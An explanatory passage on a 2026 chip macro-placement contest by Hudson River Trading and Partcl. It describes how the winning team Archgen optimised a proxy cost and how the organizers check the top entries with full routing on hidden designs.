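A 2026 contest run by the trading firm Hudson River Trading and Partcl used the same proxy, with both weights at 0.5. Teams had at most an hour per circuit to place the macros of the 17 IBM circuits. The winning team, Archgen, averaged 0.9507, where lower is better. In the 2023 assessment, the averages on these circuits were about 2.43 for AlphaChip without pre-training, 2.13 for annealing and 1.46 for RePlAce, though the contest may have used slightly different settings.

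Naveen Venkat, in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*, describes a search built closely around the scoring formula. The team started from many different layouts, improved the most promising ones with small moves, and accepted a move only if it lowered the proxy cost. In one set of runs, the team logged 11.7 million candidate moves and accepted about 2% of them. In a late version, the average wirelength, density and congestion were 0.076, 0.519 and 1.252. Wirelength contributed only about 8% of the proxy cost in that version, so the team concentrated on congestion and for a time gave it five times its official weight when choosing which moves to try.

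This was a good way to get a lower proxy cost, but it doesn't show that the layouts would make better chips. Cheng and colleagues couldn't check the IBM circuits with commercial design tools because the necessary files are faulty.

The organizers planned for this gap. According to Partcl's *macro place challenge 2026*, the seven entries with the lowest proxy costs go through full routing on different designs, including one or two hidden ones. The $20,000 grand prize depends on the resulting timing and area, and an entry can't win if its timing on any design is worse than both annealing's and RePlAce's.
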